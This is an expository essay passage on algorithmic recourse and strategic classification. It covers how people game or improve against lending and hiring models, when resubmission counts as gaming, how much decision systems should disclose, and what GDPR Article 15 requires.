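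An organisation could also recommend a higher score than the last successful one. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* trains a system to choose such targets so that they stay valid for a set period. Setting a target very high makes it more reliable but leaves hardly anyone able to reach it, so the study also counts how many people reach the recommended score. It reports a better balance between reliability and feasibility than earlier methods.

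### Models that change as people improve

If the organisation retrains its model on the results, the standard can rise even faster. *Understanding Endogenous Data Drift in Adaptive Models with Recourse-Seeking Users* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a system that accepts the top half of applicants in each round and then retrains on its own decisions. An applicant who improves but still misses the top half is recorded as refused, so the new model associates her improved features with refusal and gives similar people lower scores. In the next round, 31% to 34% of those who had followed the advice failed under a logistic model, and 46% to 65% failed under most versions of a small neural network that used the same selection and ordinary retraining.

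 The ranges cover three datasets, two of them with real credit data.

By the later rounds, both models refused nearly everyone from the original population who had not changed. The researchers' remedies made the advice much easier to follow but often less reliable. With the logistic model on one credit dataset, the average effort needed to follow it fell from 0.98 to 0.42, while the failure rate rose from 34% to 43%. The simulated system is retrained on whom it accepted, not on who would have repaid, so a lender that retrained on repayment records might not see its standards rise in the same way.

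Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments*, analyse a similar contest mathematically. Their system selects a fixed fraction of candidates and sets its scoring weights from the average profile of those selected, so the early winners determine both the standard and the direction in which everyone else must improve. In their model, the effort needed to catch up grows with the square of the distance, so someone twice as far below the threshold must put in four times as much. In a worked example, rejected candidates cannot change their university grades but can raise their scores on an admissions test. Their scores rise quickly for about 20 rounds and then level off near the maximum, and by round 40 extra points bring less benefit. In the extreme case, selection depends only on features that nobody can change, so rejected candidates have no recourse.

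Advice can also undermine itself when places are unlimited. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer whose model favours software engineers with a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree teaches people something useful, whereas GitHub activity is mostly a sign of skill, and software can fake it by posting trivial changes every day. If the employer advises rejected candidates to be more active and many of them do so, activity stops predicting skill. The next version of the model then gives it no weight, and the people who followed the advice are rejected again.

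The researchers tested this with data on college students, using a model that predicted first-year grades. When they refitted the model to data that included people who had followed standard counterfactual advice, those people's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80%. The rate did not fall for people who had been advised to improve something that causes better grades. The size of the drop partly reflects the set-up, because the researchers deliberately made the less useful change easier to make.

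Advice to make a real improvement is safer, but it can fail too. In another of their examples, 55% of candidates with a degree are qualified, and the model accepts any group in which at least half are. The rejected candidates have no degree, and none of them is qualified. Getting a degree would make about 18% of them qualified. If they all get one, and they make up 20% of the data for the next model, the qualified share of degree holders falls to about 43%, so the new model rejects everyone with a degree. This includes the reapplicants who became qualified, because the model doesn't distinguish them from the other degree holders.

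König and colleagues recommend that organisations give only advice that can improve a person's actual qualifications. Such advice would also be easier to honour, because an employer has less reason to regret accepting someone who has become a better engineer. An employer that has told candidates to post more on GitHub must either reject people who did what it asked or hire people who may be no better than before.

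## When resubmission is gaming

*Gaming* means acting to look more eligible than one is. An applicant who earns $30,000 is gaming if she writes $33,000 on her second form, but not if she gets a raise to $33,000 and reports it. The best-known model of gaming represents both as the same action.

### How people respond to a known rule

*Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules whose subjects change their inputs, at a cost, to win acceptance. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe the situation as a game with two moves. The lender announces its rule *f*, which gives +1 for an acceptance and −1 for a refusal. Each applicant, whose original input is *x*, then chooses the input *z* that she will submit. Changing *x* to *z* costs her *c*(*x*, *z*), and she picks the *z* that maximises

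$$f(z) - c(x, z)$$

Turning a refusal into an acceptance raises *f* by 2, so an applicant changes her form only if the change costs less than 2. An applicant the lender would accept anyway doesn't change her form.

Suppose every $1,000 an applicant adds to her stated income lowers her payoff by 0.5, counting the work of forging a payslip and the risk of getting caught. The applicant who scores 57 needs another $3,000, which lowers her payoff by 1.5, so she adds it. Someone who scores 56 would need $4,000, which would lower his payoff by 2, so he doesn't add it. The threshold is 60, but the lender accepts everyone whose true score is above 56.

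If the lender anticipates this, it can raise the threshold to 64. Then only people who truly score above 60 find it worthwhile to inflate their scores to 64, and the lender accepts almost exactly the people it wanted. But an applicant who truly scores 62 gets her loan only by overstating her income by $2,000. The model assumes she will do this. A real applicant who won't lie would lose the loan because the lender raised the threshold to counter other people's gaming.

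Hardt and colleagues prove that a rule-maker can find a nearly optimal threshold of this kind from past examples if the cost of a change depends in a simple way on where a person starts and ends. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. Their method also beat a standard classifier at detecting spam reviews on Apontador, a Brazilian social network, even when spammers gamed only a little.

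Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books in the family home, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who find out can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as getting an unintended advantage by means that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. This definition covers buying the books but not forging a payslip, although their mathematics applies to both.

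The model's main limitation is that it counts the rule as right if its answer fits the person's *original* input, whatever she later submits. That makes sense for the books, since a full attic doesn't change the child, but not for the applicant who got a raise by working longer hours. If the extra work also cost her 1.5, the model would treat her like the forger and count the lender with a threshold of 64 as right to refuse her at 60.

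### Improving or only looking better

Later researchers repaired this by separating changes that make a person more eligible from changes that only raise the score. One way is to ask which features cause the outcome. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, place a 2020 paper by Miller, Milli and Hardt among those that use the structural relations among features to tell manipulation from improvement. A higher income helps someone repay a loan. A landline may only be common among people who repay, in which case installing one doesn't make a person more likely to repay. Causes are hard to identify because a lender's past records can show that people with landlines repay more often without showing why.

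Another approach looks at where people put their effort. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, cite Kleinberg and Raghavan's work for the point that a well-designed classifier can lead people to invest in improving instead of gaming. Suppose the employer from the previous section, which looks at GitHub activity, also sets a coding test. An hour of practice adds 2 points to a candidate's test score and 1 to her activity score, while an hour of trivial posting adds 4 to activity and nothing to the test. If the employer weights the two scores equally, posting earns 4 points an hour and practice earns 3. If it counts the test double, practice earns 5 and posting still earns 4, so candidates have a reason to practise even though the employer neither bans nor detects trivial posts.

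Alhanouti and Naghizadeh let each person choose between manipulating, improving and doing nothing. Improving costs more but is likely to raise the score further, and people compare the increase in their chance of acceptance with the cost. Here is how that might work for the applicant who scores 57, with invented numbers:

| | Chance of reaching 58 | Chance of reaching 60 | Cost | Net gain at threshold 58 | Net gain at threshold 60 |
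|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate | 90% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Improve | 100% | 90% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

She manipulates if the threshold is 58, improves if it is 60, and would probably do neither if it were 70. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find the same pattern in their general model. A firm that anticipates these choices and cares only about its own profit sets a stricter threshold, which steers unqualified people towards improving. Qualified people whose scores are too low can still be accepted by manipulating, and the firm allows this because it gains from accepting them.

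Repeated attempts can undo this effect. If the applicant could try to manipulate up to four times, with an independent 50% chance of success each time, her probability of succeeding would be about 94% and her expected cost about 0.19. Her net gain would be 0.75, more than she would gain by improving, even at the stricter threshold.

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) is more pessimistic about single tests. In its model, a point gained by gaming counts as much as a point gained by improving, and gaming is easier, so anyone who faces one test games it. The two papers differ because Alhanouti and Naghizadeh assume that improving raises scores more than gaming does. Which assumption fits depends on the system. A year of study probably raises an exam score more than a crib sheet does, but a forged payslip can show any income.

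Huang and colleagues make improvement worthwhile by adding more tests. A person moves up or down a series of levels with growing rewards, or stays where she is if the classifier declines to decide. Improvement carries over to the next test, though some skill fades, while gaming has to start again from nothing. Suppose a person needs 10 extra points at every test, gaming takes 1 unit of effort per point, improving takes 1.5, and she keeps 80% of what she has learned between tests. For a single test, gaming takes 10 units of effort and improving takes 15. Over five tests, gaming takes 50 units but improving takes only 27, because after the first test she just has to replace 2 lost points each time.

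The levels also have to get harder gradually. Huang and colleagues note that under some other sequences, gaming is the better strategy and completely unqualified people reach very high levels. They mainly compare someone who never games with someone who never improves, but real people can combine gaming and improvement.

### Four conditions for gaming

These models assume that people know the rule and can change their inputs at a known price. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that this is true less often than companies and governments claim. In their view, telling people about a rule cannot seriously increase harmful gaming unless four conditions hold together:

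- The rule relies on a weak *proxy*, a stand-in that is only loosely tied to what the decision-maker really wants to know.
- People can change the features in question.
- Changing them is worth the cost, separately and in combination.
- The changes raise people's scores without making them more eligible.

The argument that weak proxies are easier to game is persuasive. A software company could screen candidates by their subscriptions to computer magazines or by their grades in software engineering. Anyone can subscribe to a magazine, but most people can get good grades only by learning the subject. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) compare volunteering once for 10 hours with volunteering 10 hours a week for five years, as tests of commitment for a job at a charity. Someone with no interest in the work might put in 10 hours to get the job but would be unlikely to put in 2,600. The authors allow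 for exceptions where a strong proxy is linked to the trait only by accident. For example, entering a gang's hideout is an excellent sign of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves.

A person who cannot change a fact may still be able to lie about it, so it is harder than it looks to tell which features people can change. Canadian banks disclose how they assess mortgage risk, and Cofone and Strandburg see no gaming there because the criteria are things like income, employment and liquid assets. They think false reports matter little in practice, since decision-makers can check with third parties. That is reasonable for a bank with access to payroll records, but less so for a system that reads CVs and letters, where nearly everything comes from the applicant and checking each claim takes far more work than scoring it.

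The most dated part of the argument is its assumption about how much effort gaming takes. In 2019, Cofone and Strandburg expected complex models to be hard to game, because a person would have to understand how many features combine and then change several of them together. Someone who can resubmit doesn't need to understand the model, because she can try variations and keep whatever works, as in the earlier experiment with optimised additions to Jev's inputs. Language models have also made it almost effortless to write each new version of a letter. Complexity still protects facts that are hard to change and easy to check, since trying more variations doesn't make it any easier to earn another $3,000.

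The condition about eligibility excludes much strategic behaviour from gaming. A person who starts paying her debts on time because she has heard that lenders care about it is acting strategically, but she is also becoming a better borrower. More controversially, Cofone and Strandburg also exclude some deception. They imagine a prisoner who would never commit a violent crime but might be rearrested for a drug offence. The parole board only wants to keep violent people in prison, but its algorithm predicts rearrests of any kind. If the prisoner lies about a drug addiction and gets parole, the lie has corrected the algorithm's mistake. Cofone and Strandburg find it easier to accept that deception isn't gaming when a job applicant changes a name to avoid racial bias.

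The 2026 paper distinguishes gaming, which turns correct refusals into false acceptances, from *strategic error correction*, which turns false refusals into correct acceptances. A system's error record can therefore help indicate which is more likely. An accurate system is usually hard to game, and a very inaccurate one makes so many mistakes that gaming hardly makes it worse. Between these extremes, both are possible. If such a system makes the two kinds of error about equally often and treats social groups alike, Cofone and Strandburg see no general reason to expect more gaming than correction, so an organisation that objects to disclosure should have to justify its objection.

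They want this explanation because the organisation has its own interests. An employer with plenty of good applicants loses little when it wrongly rejects one of them, and it may prefer not to reveal how often that happens. If an employer's system already accepts many unqualified people, the employer's sudden concern about gaming deserves suspicion.

But balanced errors are weaker evidence than Cofone and Strandburg suggest, because they don't reflect how many qualified and unqualified people the system has refused. In the earlier example of 1,000 loan applicants, the lender made 40 errors of each kind, yet it refused 760 unqualified people and only 40 qualified ones. A trick that worked equally well for everyone refused would create 19 false acceptances for every false refusal it corrected. A change to an application could correct more errors than it created only if it were far easier for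 qualified people to make, as sending a genuine payslip is.

### Is an identical rerun gaming?

All these accounts concern people who change something. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) borrow a list of four gaming strategies from the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky: avoiding detection, changing one's behavior, creating false alarms to overwhelm the system, and reporting false information. Sending the same form again is not on the list. Cofone and Strandburg also assume that an unmodified model returns the same result for the same input, which would make a rerun pointless. Identical inputs do give identical results with the lender's original formula, but not with a generative model that samples its answers.

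A rerun isn't improvement, and it doesn't fit the definition of gaming either, because the applicant looks exactly as eligible as before and every figure on the form is still true. A successful rerun may correct a mistake or create one, depending on whether the applicant is qualified, so thinking in terms of errors doesn't settle how to classify reruns.

There is a good case for seeing a rerun as a fair second look. Suppose two applicants both average 62, with scores that vary as much as GPT-6 Luna's. One passes and the other is among the 31% who fail. The lender has no reason to treat them differently, and the applicant it refused is only asking for the chance the other already had. She didn't choose a noisy system, and people routinely ask for a second opinion when a doctor could easily have decided differently.

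The case against resubmitting an unchanged loan application is that the applicant uses luck selectively. She ignores every refusal and stops at the first acceptance, whereas a patient who wants a second opinion has to take it seriously if it is worse than the first. People whom the lender accepted by luck never ask it to reconsider. The extra chances go to whoever is most persistent or has the best software. If the lender can make only a limited number of loans, each lucky acceptance takes one from someone else. Otherwise, the lender bears the extra defaults and may pass the cost on to other borrowers.

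This objection is mostly to how the applicant counts the answers. Suppose the lender runs each form three times, again with GPT-6 Luna's spread. If one passing score is enough, the applicant who averages 62 gets her loan 97% of the time, but the one who averages 57 also gets it 55% of the time. If two passing scores are needed, those figures fall to about 77% and 14%. Anyone who wants a second look for accuracy should be willing to have all the answers count.

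The lender is responsible for the noise in its decisions, so it can hardly blame an applicant for openly asking for one rerun. It has more reason to object to someone who submits a truthful form thirty times and presents the single acceptance as if it were the only answer. The under-16s who repeated their face scans until one passed are a clearer case, because they knew the correct answer was no.

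### Four questions for hard cases

Based on the arguments so far, four questions help identify gaming. Is the content true? Does the change reflect what the decision is meant to assess, such as ability to repay or to do a job? Does the person hide failed attempts? Who is worse off if the attempt succeeds? The table applies these questions to five cases that the definition of gaming alone doesn't clearly settle.

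| Case | Content true? | Change tracks the purpose? | Failed attempts hidden? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A qualified applicant reruns her form after a wrong refusal | Yes | No change | Only if the lender keeps no record | Rivals, if places are limited |
| A candidate rewords a truthful CV for an AI screener | Yes | If the new version is clearer | Often | Candidates who don't reword |
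| A candidate stuffs a CV with keywords | Sometimes | No | Often | The employer and better candidates |
| An honest student rewords an essay until an AI-text detector passes it | Yes | No | Usually | Mostly the student |
| Someone sends test queries on behalf of others | No, unless labelled as tests | No decision wanted | Usually | The lender, and perhaps other applicants |

Applicants should normally tell the truth, even when a lie would lead to the right decision. Cofone and Strandburg's account would excuse a qualified applicant who lied about her income and so got a loan she deserved. But the lender cannot tell her apart from unqualified people who tell the same lie, and if it tolerated false figures whenever the outcome seemed right, it could no longer rely on the figures applicants gave. It would also have been better for her to correct whatever mistake had led to the refusal. The exception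 for names is easier to defend because a name should not affect the decision, though leaving the name out would often work as well as giving a false one.

**The wrongly refused applicant.** If the qualified applicant reruns her form instead of lying, she does nothing wrong, and the lender gains a good customer. But the lender can't allow reruns only for qualified applicants, because if it knew who they were, it would have accepted them already. Many unqualified applicants also sincerely believe that the lender made a mistake. A policy of unlimited reruns therefore needs a separate defence, based on what happens when everyone uses it.

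*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) shows what truthful rewording can involve. Its benchmark includes four new versions of each of 102 CVs. One adds repetitive summaries, one turns bullet points into paragraphs, one polishes the tone without adding skills, and one imitates the jumbled text that software can produce when it extracts a CV from a file. Of the 510 CVs, including the originals, 505 passed an automatic check for changes in substance.

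These changes don't all have the same justification. Repairing a jumbled layout corrects an error, because it helps the screener extract facts it would otherwise miss. A more polished tone is some evidence of how well a candidate would do a writing job, but very little evidence of how well they would do warehouse work. The rewording is honest in both cases, and an employer that selects warehouse workers by the polish of their applications is using a weak proxy for ability.

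Rewording tools can help candidates stay honest or make it easier for them to misrepresent themselves. *Career-Aware Resume Tailoring via Multi-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Provenance Tracking*, a 2026 case study, describes software that rewrites a CV to suit a job description and then checks it for unsupported claims, invented employers and phrasing that sounds machine-written. The software can then rewrite the text once more. It also scores the result using five formulas that imitate screening systems, so a candidate can compare versions before an employer sees any of them.

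Tailoring seems to be widespread, though the evidence comes mostly from surveys. Research by the British jobs site CV-Library found that people were changing their CVs because they thought an AI might read them (Jones, 2026, *Jobseekers writing their CVs for robots rather than humans, study suggests*). In the company's survey of nearly 500 recruiters, 79% said that AI-generated CVs had surged over the past year and 81% said that AI had made CVs more alike (FM Business Daily, *AI is Standardising CVs and Reshaping Hiring Decisions, According to Research*). These are recruiters' impressions, and they don't show whether tailored CVs win more interviews. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite a 2025 study in which candidates presented themselves as more analytical when they expected an algorithm to assess them.

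If tailoring does work, its benefits shrink as more candidates do it. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) make the general point that a signal carries no information once everyone displays it. When every CV is equally polished, nobody gains from the polish, but a candidate who doesn't polish hers may fall behind. A candidate can then be blameless for rewording her CV even though candidates as a group would be better off if nobody did.

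**Keyword stuffing** can mean several things. A candidate who knows Python but forgot to mention it should add it. If she mentions it twelve times, she is still telling the truth, but the repetition gives no further evidence of her ability. If she copies the whole list of required skills from the advertisement, including those she lacks, she is lying. The last two are gaming, since both make her look better qualified than she is.

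How much stuffing helps depends on how the screener scores CVs. The imitation formulas in the tailoring study suggest why simple scoring rules are vulnerable. One gives skills 50% of the weight, responsibilities 30% and qualifications 20%. Under that formula, a candidate who raised her skills match from 20% to 100% by copying the advertisement would gain 40 points out of 100 without changing anything else. If skills had a weight of 30%, she would gain 24.

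An AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Suppose a student writes an essay herself, then rewords it until the detector passes it. She isn't trying to look better than she is, but her changes have nothing to do with authorship and may make the essay worse.

She may still have good reason to check. Suppose 20 students in a group of 200 hand in machine-written essays, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of honest ones. If nobody checks in advance, it flags 18 cheats and 9 honest students. If all the cheats check and reword until they pass, it flags only the 9 honest students. If the honest students do the same, it flags no one, and the teacher learns nothing from a pass. So an honest student who checks is protecting herself from a test that other people's retries have already made unreliable. Drafts or a conversation about the essay would be better evidence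 for both her and the teacher, because a student who wrote the essay can usually produce drafts and discuss the essay more easily than one who didn't.

**Test queries for others.** Suppose a charity sends a lender 40 pairs of invented applications, each pair identical except for the applicant's name, to see whether the lender discriminates. A consultant sends 80 invented applications to find the income cut-off and sells the answer. Neither wants a loan, but the charity's queries could expose a mistake that no single applicant would notice, and people the lender has wrongly refused stand to benefit most.

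Whether the consultant is helping clients with recourse or with gaming depends on what they do next. A client who learns that she needs to pay off $3,000 of debt, and does so, has used the advice for recourse, but one who learns that she needs another $3,000 of income, and claims income that she doesn't have, is gaming the system. Either way, the lender pays to process the forms, and if it later trains a model on them, the invented applicants could distort its decisions about real ones. Stewart's proposed interface would avoid both the deception and the contaminated data by labelling the forms as tests and keeping them separate from real applications.

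## What a system should reveal

A lender that refuses an applicant has to decide how much to tell her. A detailed explanation saves an honest applicant from guessing what went wrong, but it also helps people who plan to lie on their next application. How much it helps them depends mainly on whether the lender can check the information they submit.

### Seven levels of disclosure

The lender could give the applicant who scored 57 any of the seven disclosures below, listed roughly from least to most revealing.

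| Disclosure | In the example | What an honest applicant gains | What a gamer gains | What a group pooling results gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare decision | "Refused" | No idea what to fix | A yes or no for each lie | A slow way to map the boundary |
| Reason | "Debts too high for income" | Which records to check, what to improve | Which figures to falsify, but not by how much | A list of the fields that matter |
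| Score | "57" | A way to see whether a correction helped | The effect of each false change | The weights of a simple formula |
| Distance to the threshold | "3 points short" | A sense of whether to reapply | How large an effect the lie must have | The threshold as well as the weights |
| Counterfactual explanation | "Accepted with an income of $33,000" | A definite goal | A false figure that will work | Targets to copy from one another |
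| Full rule | "35 + income − debts, minimum 60" | A way to check the decision and plan ahead | The cheapest lie, without a single attempt | Nothing left to discover |
| Test interface | Up to 50 trial forms | A way to find errors and irrelevant influences | Risk-free practice | More trials to divide up |

The order is only approximate. For a linear rule, one counterfactual explanation can reveal as much as the full formula, while a test interface that lets people change only their names may reveal less than a score.

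More detail isn't always more useful to an honest applicant either. In the earlier example, the lender had recorded the applicant's debts as $11,000 instead of $8,000, and the counterfactual explanation led her to try to earn more money. "Debts too high" would at least have made her look at the debt figure. A copy of the data the lender used would have been best, because it would have shown her the mistake at once. A gamer gains almost nothing from that copy, since he already knows what he wrote.

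How much the other disclosures help someone gaming the system depends on which facts they concern. If the lender checks incomes with employers, telling applicants that they would be accepted with an income of $33,000 helps only those who can earn that much. But anyone can quickly follow advice to describe their work history more confidently.

People also pool results for honest reasons. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German campaign that asked the public to donate data so it could work out how the country's secret SCHUFA credit score is calculated. A lender that reveals little may therefore only delay the discovery of its rule, and the first people to discover it may not be those who most need to know.

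### How secrecy can make decisions worse

When a lender conceals its rule, applicants respond to their best guess at it. Ghalme and colleagues study a lender that sets a strict rule because it expects gaming, then keeps the rule secret, hoping for extra protection.

The earlier lender raised its threshold from 60 to 64 because it wanted everyone who truly scored above 60 and expected them to inflate their scores to 64. Suppose it now hides the threshold, and applicants conclude from their friends' results that it is 62. Someone who truly scores 61 inflates her score to 62, and someone who truly scores 63 thinks she is safe and changes nothing. The lender refuses both of them, along with everyone else who truly scores between 60 and 64, because the guess was two points too low. If applicants guessed 66 instead, people who truly score between 60 and 62 would decide that the threshold was out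 of reach, and the lender would lose them.

Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the *price of opacity*:

$$\text{err}(f, \hat{f}) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

Here err(*f*, *f̂*) is the share of wrong decisions when the lender uses the rule *f* and applicants respond to their estimate of it, *f̂*. The second term is the share when applicants know the rule. The price can be negative, because some of the people who guess wrongly may be people the lender would have been wrong to accept. But it must be positive if secrecy changes more than twice as many decisions as the open rule gets wrong. Suppose the open rule gets 5% of decisions wrong and secrecy changes 12% of them. At most 5% can be corrections, so at least 7% must be new mistakes, and the lender ends up worse off.

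The researchers tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site, using six features borrowers can change, such as how much they ask for. Each simulated applicant estimated the rule from a sample of other people's results. With small samples, secrecy reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the creditworthy applicants were denied loans they would have got under an open rule. Even with 4,096 examples each, far more than a real applicant would have, secrecy reduced accuracy by about 4 points.

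People with few contacts did worst. In one case drawn from the site's social network, a borrower would have got a loan if she had reported her true figures. All but one of her contacts had been turned down, so she misjudged the rule, changed her figures and was refused.

These results depend on the lender's strictness. If a lender raises its threshold because it expects everyone to inflate their scores, hiding the threshold makes it harder for people to inflate them enough. The lender could adjust for this if it could predict people's guesses about the threshold, but Ghalme and colleagues consider that unrealistic. The experiment also used Prosper's own risk ratings as the correct answers, not whether people repaid.

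Secrecy may do more harm if the rule keeps changing. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers a decision-maker that learns from its mistakes as people apply one after another. Applicants know the past rules but not the current one, as students may know last year's admission cut-offs but not this year's. They respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it, with γ between 0 and 1. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or by the in-degree of the manipulation graph.

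The first factor reflects how long people remember old rules. Suppose a lender used to ask for bank statements and now asks for payslips, and each applicant sends only one of the two. The new rule must be in force for seven rounds to outweigh the old one if γ is 0.9, and for 69 rounds if γ is 0.99. Until then, qualified applicants keep sending the wrong document.

The manipulation graph shows which inputs people can turn into which others, and its in-degree is the largest number of inputs that people can turn into the same one. If people with 20 different backgrounds can all produce the same polished CV, the in-degree is at least 20. An employer that wrongly rejects this CV can't tell which of the 20 backgrounds it should have accepted, so it learns little from the mistake. When the rule is open, the standard model assumes that people who can't get in leave their CVs unchanged, so a rejected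 CV shows the candidate's real background.

Shao and colleagues prove that each factor is unavoidable in some cases, but a typical lender may do much better. Their model assumes that some rule would classify everyone correctly, that the decision-maker uses no randomness, and that it learns after each decision whether it was right. A lender rarely learns this after refusing an applicant. The memory effect would also fade if the lender kept the same rule for years.

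### Telling people part of the rule

A lender can reveal part of its decision rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a technology company that tells candidates the interview topics in advance and a lender that says it ignores collateral. In the paper's model, applicants start with shared beliefs about which rule the lender might be using, and the lender can truthfully rule out some of the possibilities. Each applicant then picks the input that maximises their estimated chance of acceptance minus the cost of the change.

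Here is one of their examples, converted to the lender's scores. Anyone whose true score is 58 or more is qualified, and the lender has set its threshold at 60. Applicants think there is a 20% chance that the threshold is 56, a 10% chance that it is 60 and a 70% chance that it is 62. They gain 1 from being accepted and lose 0.1 for each point by which they inflate their score.

| What the lender says | Unqualified applicant, true score 55 | Qualified applicant, true score 59 |
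|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Inflates to 62 and gets in | Inflates to 62 and gets in |
| "The threshold is 60" | Inflates to 60 and gets in | Inflates to 60 and gets in |
| "The threshold is either 56 or 60" | Inflates to 56 and fails | Inflates to 60 and gets in |

The third statement rules out 62, so applicants think 56 is twice as likely as 60. Inflating to 56 gives the unqualified applicant a two-thirds chance for 0.1, a net gain of 0.57. Inflating to 60 makes success certain for 0.5, a net gain of 0.5, so he stops at 56. The qualified applicant already has a two-thirds chance, and one more point makes her certain of success for 0.1. The lender gets both decisions right, which neither silence nor full disclosure achieves.

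This result would not hold if applicants could try again. Once the unqualified applicant is refused at 56, he knows that the threshold is 60, and he can inflate his score to 60 and be accepted. The lender's true disclosure also works only because applicants hold a mistaken belief. A qualified applicant who scores 59 and refuses to lie is rejected in all three cases.

Telling candidates the topics of an interview in advance is easier to defend. It helps a capable candidate, who needs an evening to revise them, more than one who would have to learn them from scratch. Resubmission doesn't remove this advantage, because the second candidate still has to learn the subject.

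Cohen and colleagues also prove two general results for a lender that ranks people by a single score and sets its threshold no lower than the true qualifying line. Full disclosure produces the fewest false refusals, because every qualified person who can reach the threshold knows where it is. But disclosing nothing never produces more false acceptances than full disclosure, and sometimes produces far fewer. In one example, the lender's accuracy is 55% if people know the threshold and 100% if they don't, because nearly everyone underestimates it and unqualified people stop just short of it.

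That example is compatible with the results of Ghalme and colleagues because different people guess badly in each. In the loan experiment by Ghalme and colleagues, many qualified people failed because they guessed badly, while in the example from Cohen and colleagues the unqualified people guess badly. A lender that worries mainly about false refusals therefore has a strong reason to be open. One that worries mainly about defaults has some reason for secrecy, but only while applicants stay misinformed, which becomes less likely with each resubmission.

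### Why a lender might withhold advice

Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025), in *To Give or Not to Give?*, question the assumption in most research on recourse that the lender will give advice to anyone who asks. In their model, a refused applicant can follow the lender's advice and really improve, or copy the details of someone known to qualify. People share successful applications and the advice they receive, as they do on forums about graduate admissions and loans. Advice is especially useful for copying because it describes someone who only just qualifies, so an applicant can match it with a smaller lie.

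The lender gains 1 from each loan repaid and loses 1 from each default. If it advises one person, who pays off her debts and becomes a good borrower, it gains 1. If she posts the advice online and two unqualified people copy the figures, get loans and default, it loses 2. A lender that cares only about its own returns would rather not have advised her, even though the advice was good and she followed it.

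Chen and colleagues simulated this with data on law students, incomes and German borrowers. Each successful application or piece of advice had a 70% chance of becoming public. As the lender advised more people, a smaller share of refused applicants chose to improve and a larger share chose to copy. The lender often did best by withholding advice from many or most refused applicants. That made it harder to qualify honestly, often more so for disadvantaged groups.

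The researchers propose a subsidy that makes improvement cheaper, such as free courses in managing money. When the subsidy covered the whole cost, everyone chose to improve. Small subsidies sometimes widened the gap between groups, because they mostly helped people who were already close to qualifying. The simulations used randomly chosen costs for improving and lying, so they show that lenders can benefit from withholding information but don't measure how many real lenders withhold it.

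They also assume that the lender can't tell a copied form from a true one. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) examines what happens when it can. It models many lenders and applicants who gradually adopt whichever strategies earn them the most. Lenders are moderate or strict. Qualified applicants either do nothing or spend 5 to look even better, while unqualified ones spend 1 on faking or 5 on real improvement. A loan is worth 50 to an applicant. A lender earns 10 from a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one.

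At first, moderate lenders can't detect fakes. Strict lenders can, but they also refuse qualified people who have made no extra effort and unqualified people who have improved. If strategies start out evenly mixed, every lender becomes strict, every qualified applicant makes unnecessary improvements, and every unqualified one fakes. The fakers don't get loans, but they wouldn't get them by improving either, and faking takes less effort.

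Now suppose that strict lenders tell the people they refuse how to qualify, accept those who do it, and still catch the fakers. With these numbers, improving is a better choice than faking whenever more than 8% of lenders are strict. From the same even mix, all the unqualified applicants end up improving, and about 65% of lenders end up strict. Qualified applicants still pay for improvements they don't need. From some other starting points, the system cycles as lenders relax, faking spreads, lenders tighten their rules, and people start improving again.

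Better detection helped more than advice in this model. When moderate lenders could spot every fake, 96% of starting points led to moderate lenders, real improvement and no wasted effort by qualified applicants. Couto and colleagues accept that perfect detection is unlikely in practice, so they turn to advice.

The two studies reach different conclusions about advice because only one lets people copy it without being caught. A lender can apply this to each fact separately. It can safely name an exact target for income or debt if it checks those figures, and give only a general reason when the refusal depends on something it can't check, such as the wording of a letter. A lender that wants to keep its targets vague would often do better to improve its checks.

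### What the law requires

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The main authority on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The information the agency gave her, however, suggested that her credit was very good.

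An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that she should receive the agency's formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores to check them against. The EU court held instead that she had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied. Giving her a complicated formula would not satisfy this right. The agency did not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm, but it could not refuse to explain its system because it was complex.

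The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The ruling also treats her credit profile as personal data that she has a right to see, so it covers scores as well as reasons. It does not require a company to state its threshold, but a counterfactual explanation can reveal a point on the decision boundary anyway.

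A company can't refuse just by calling the information a trade secret, and the court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise one. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she sees. This suits a lender that is honestly worried about gaming, because a judge can examine the exact rule while the applicant receives only what she needs to challenge the decision.

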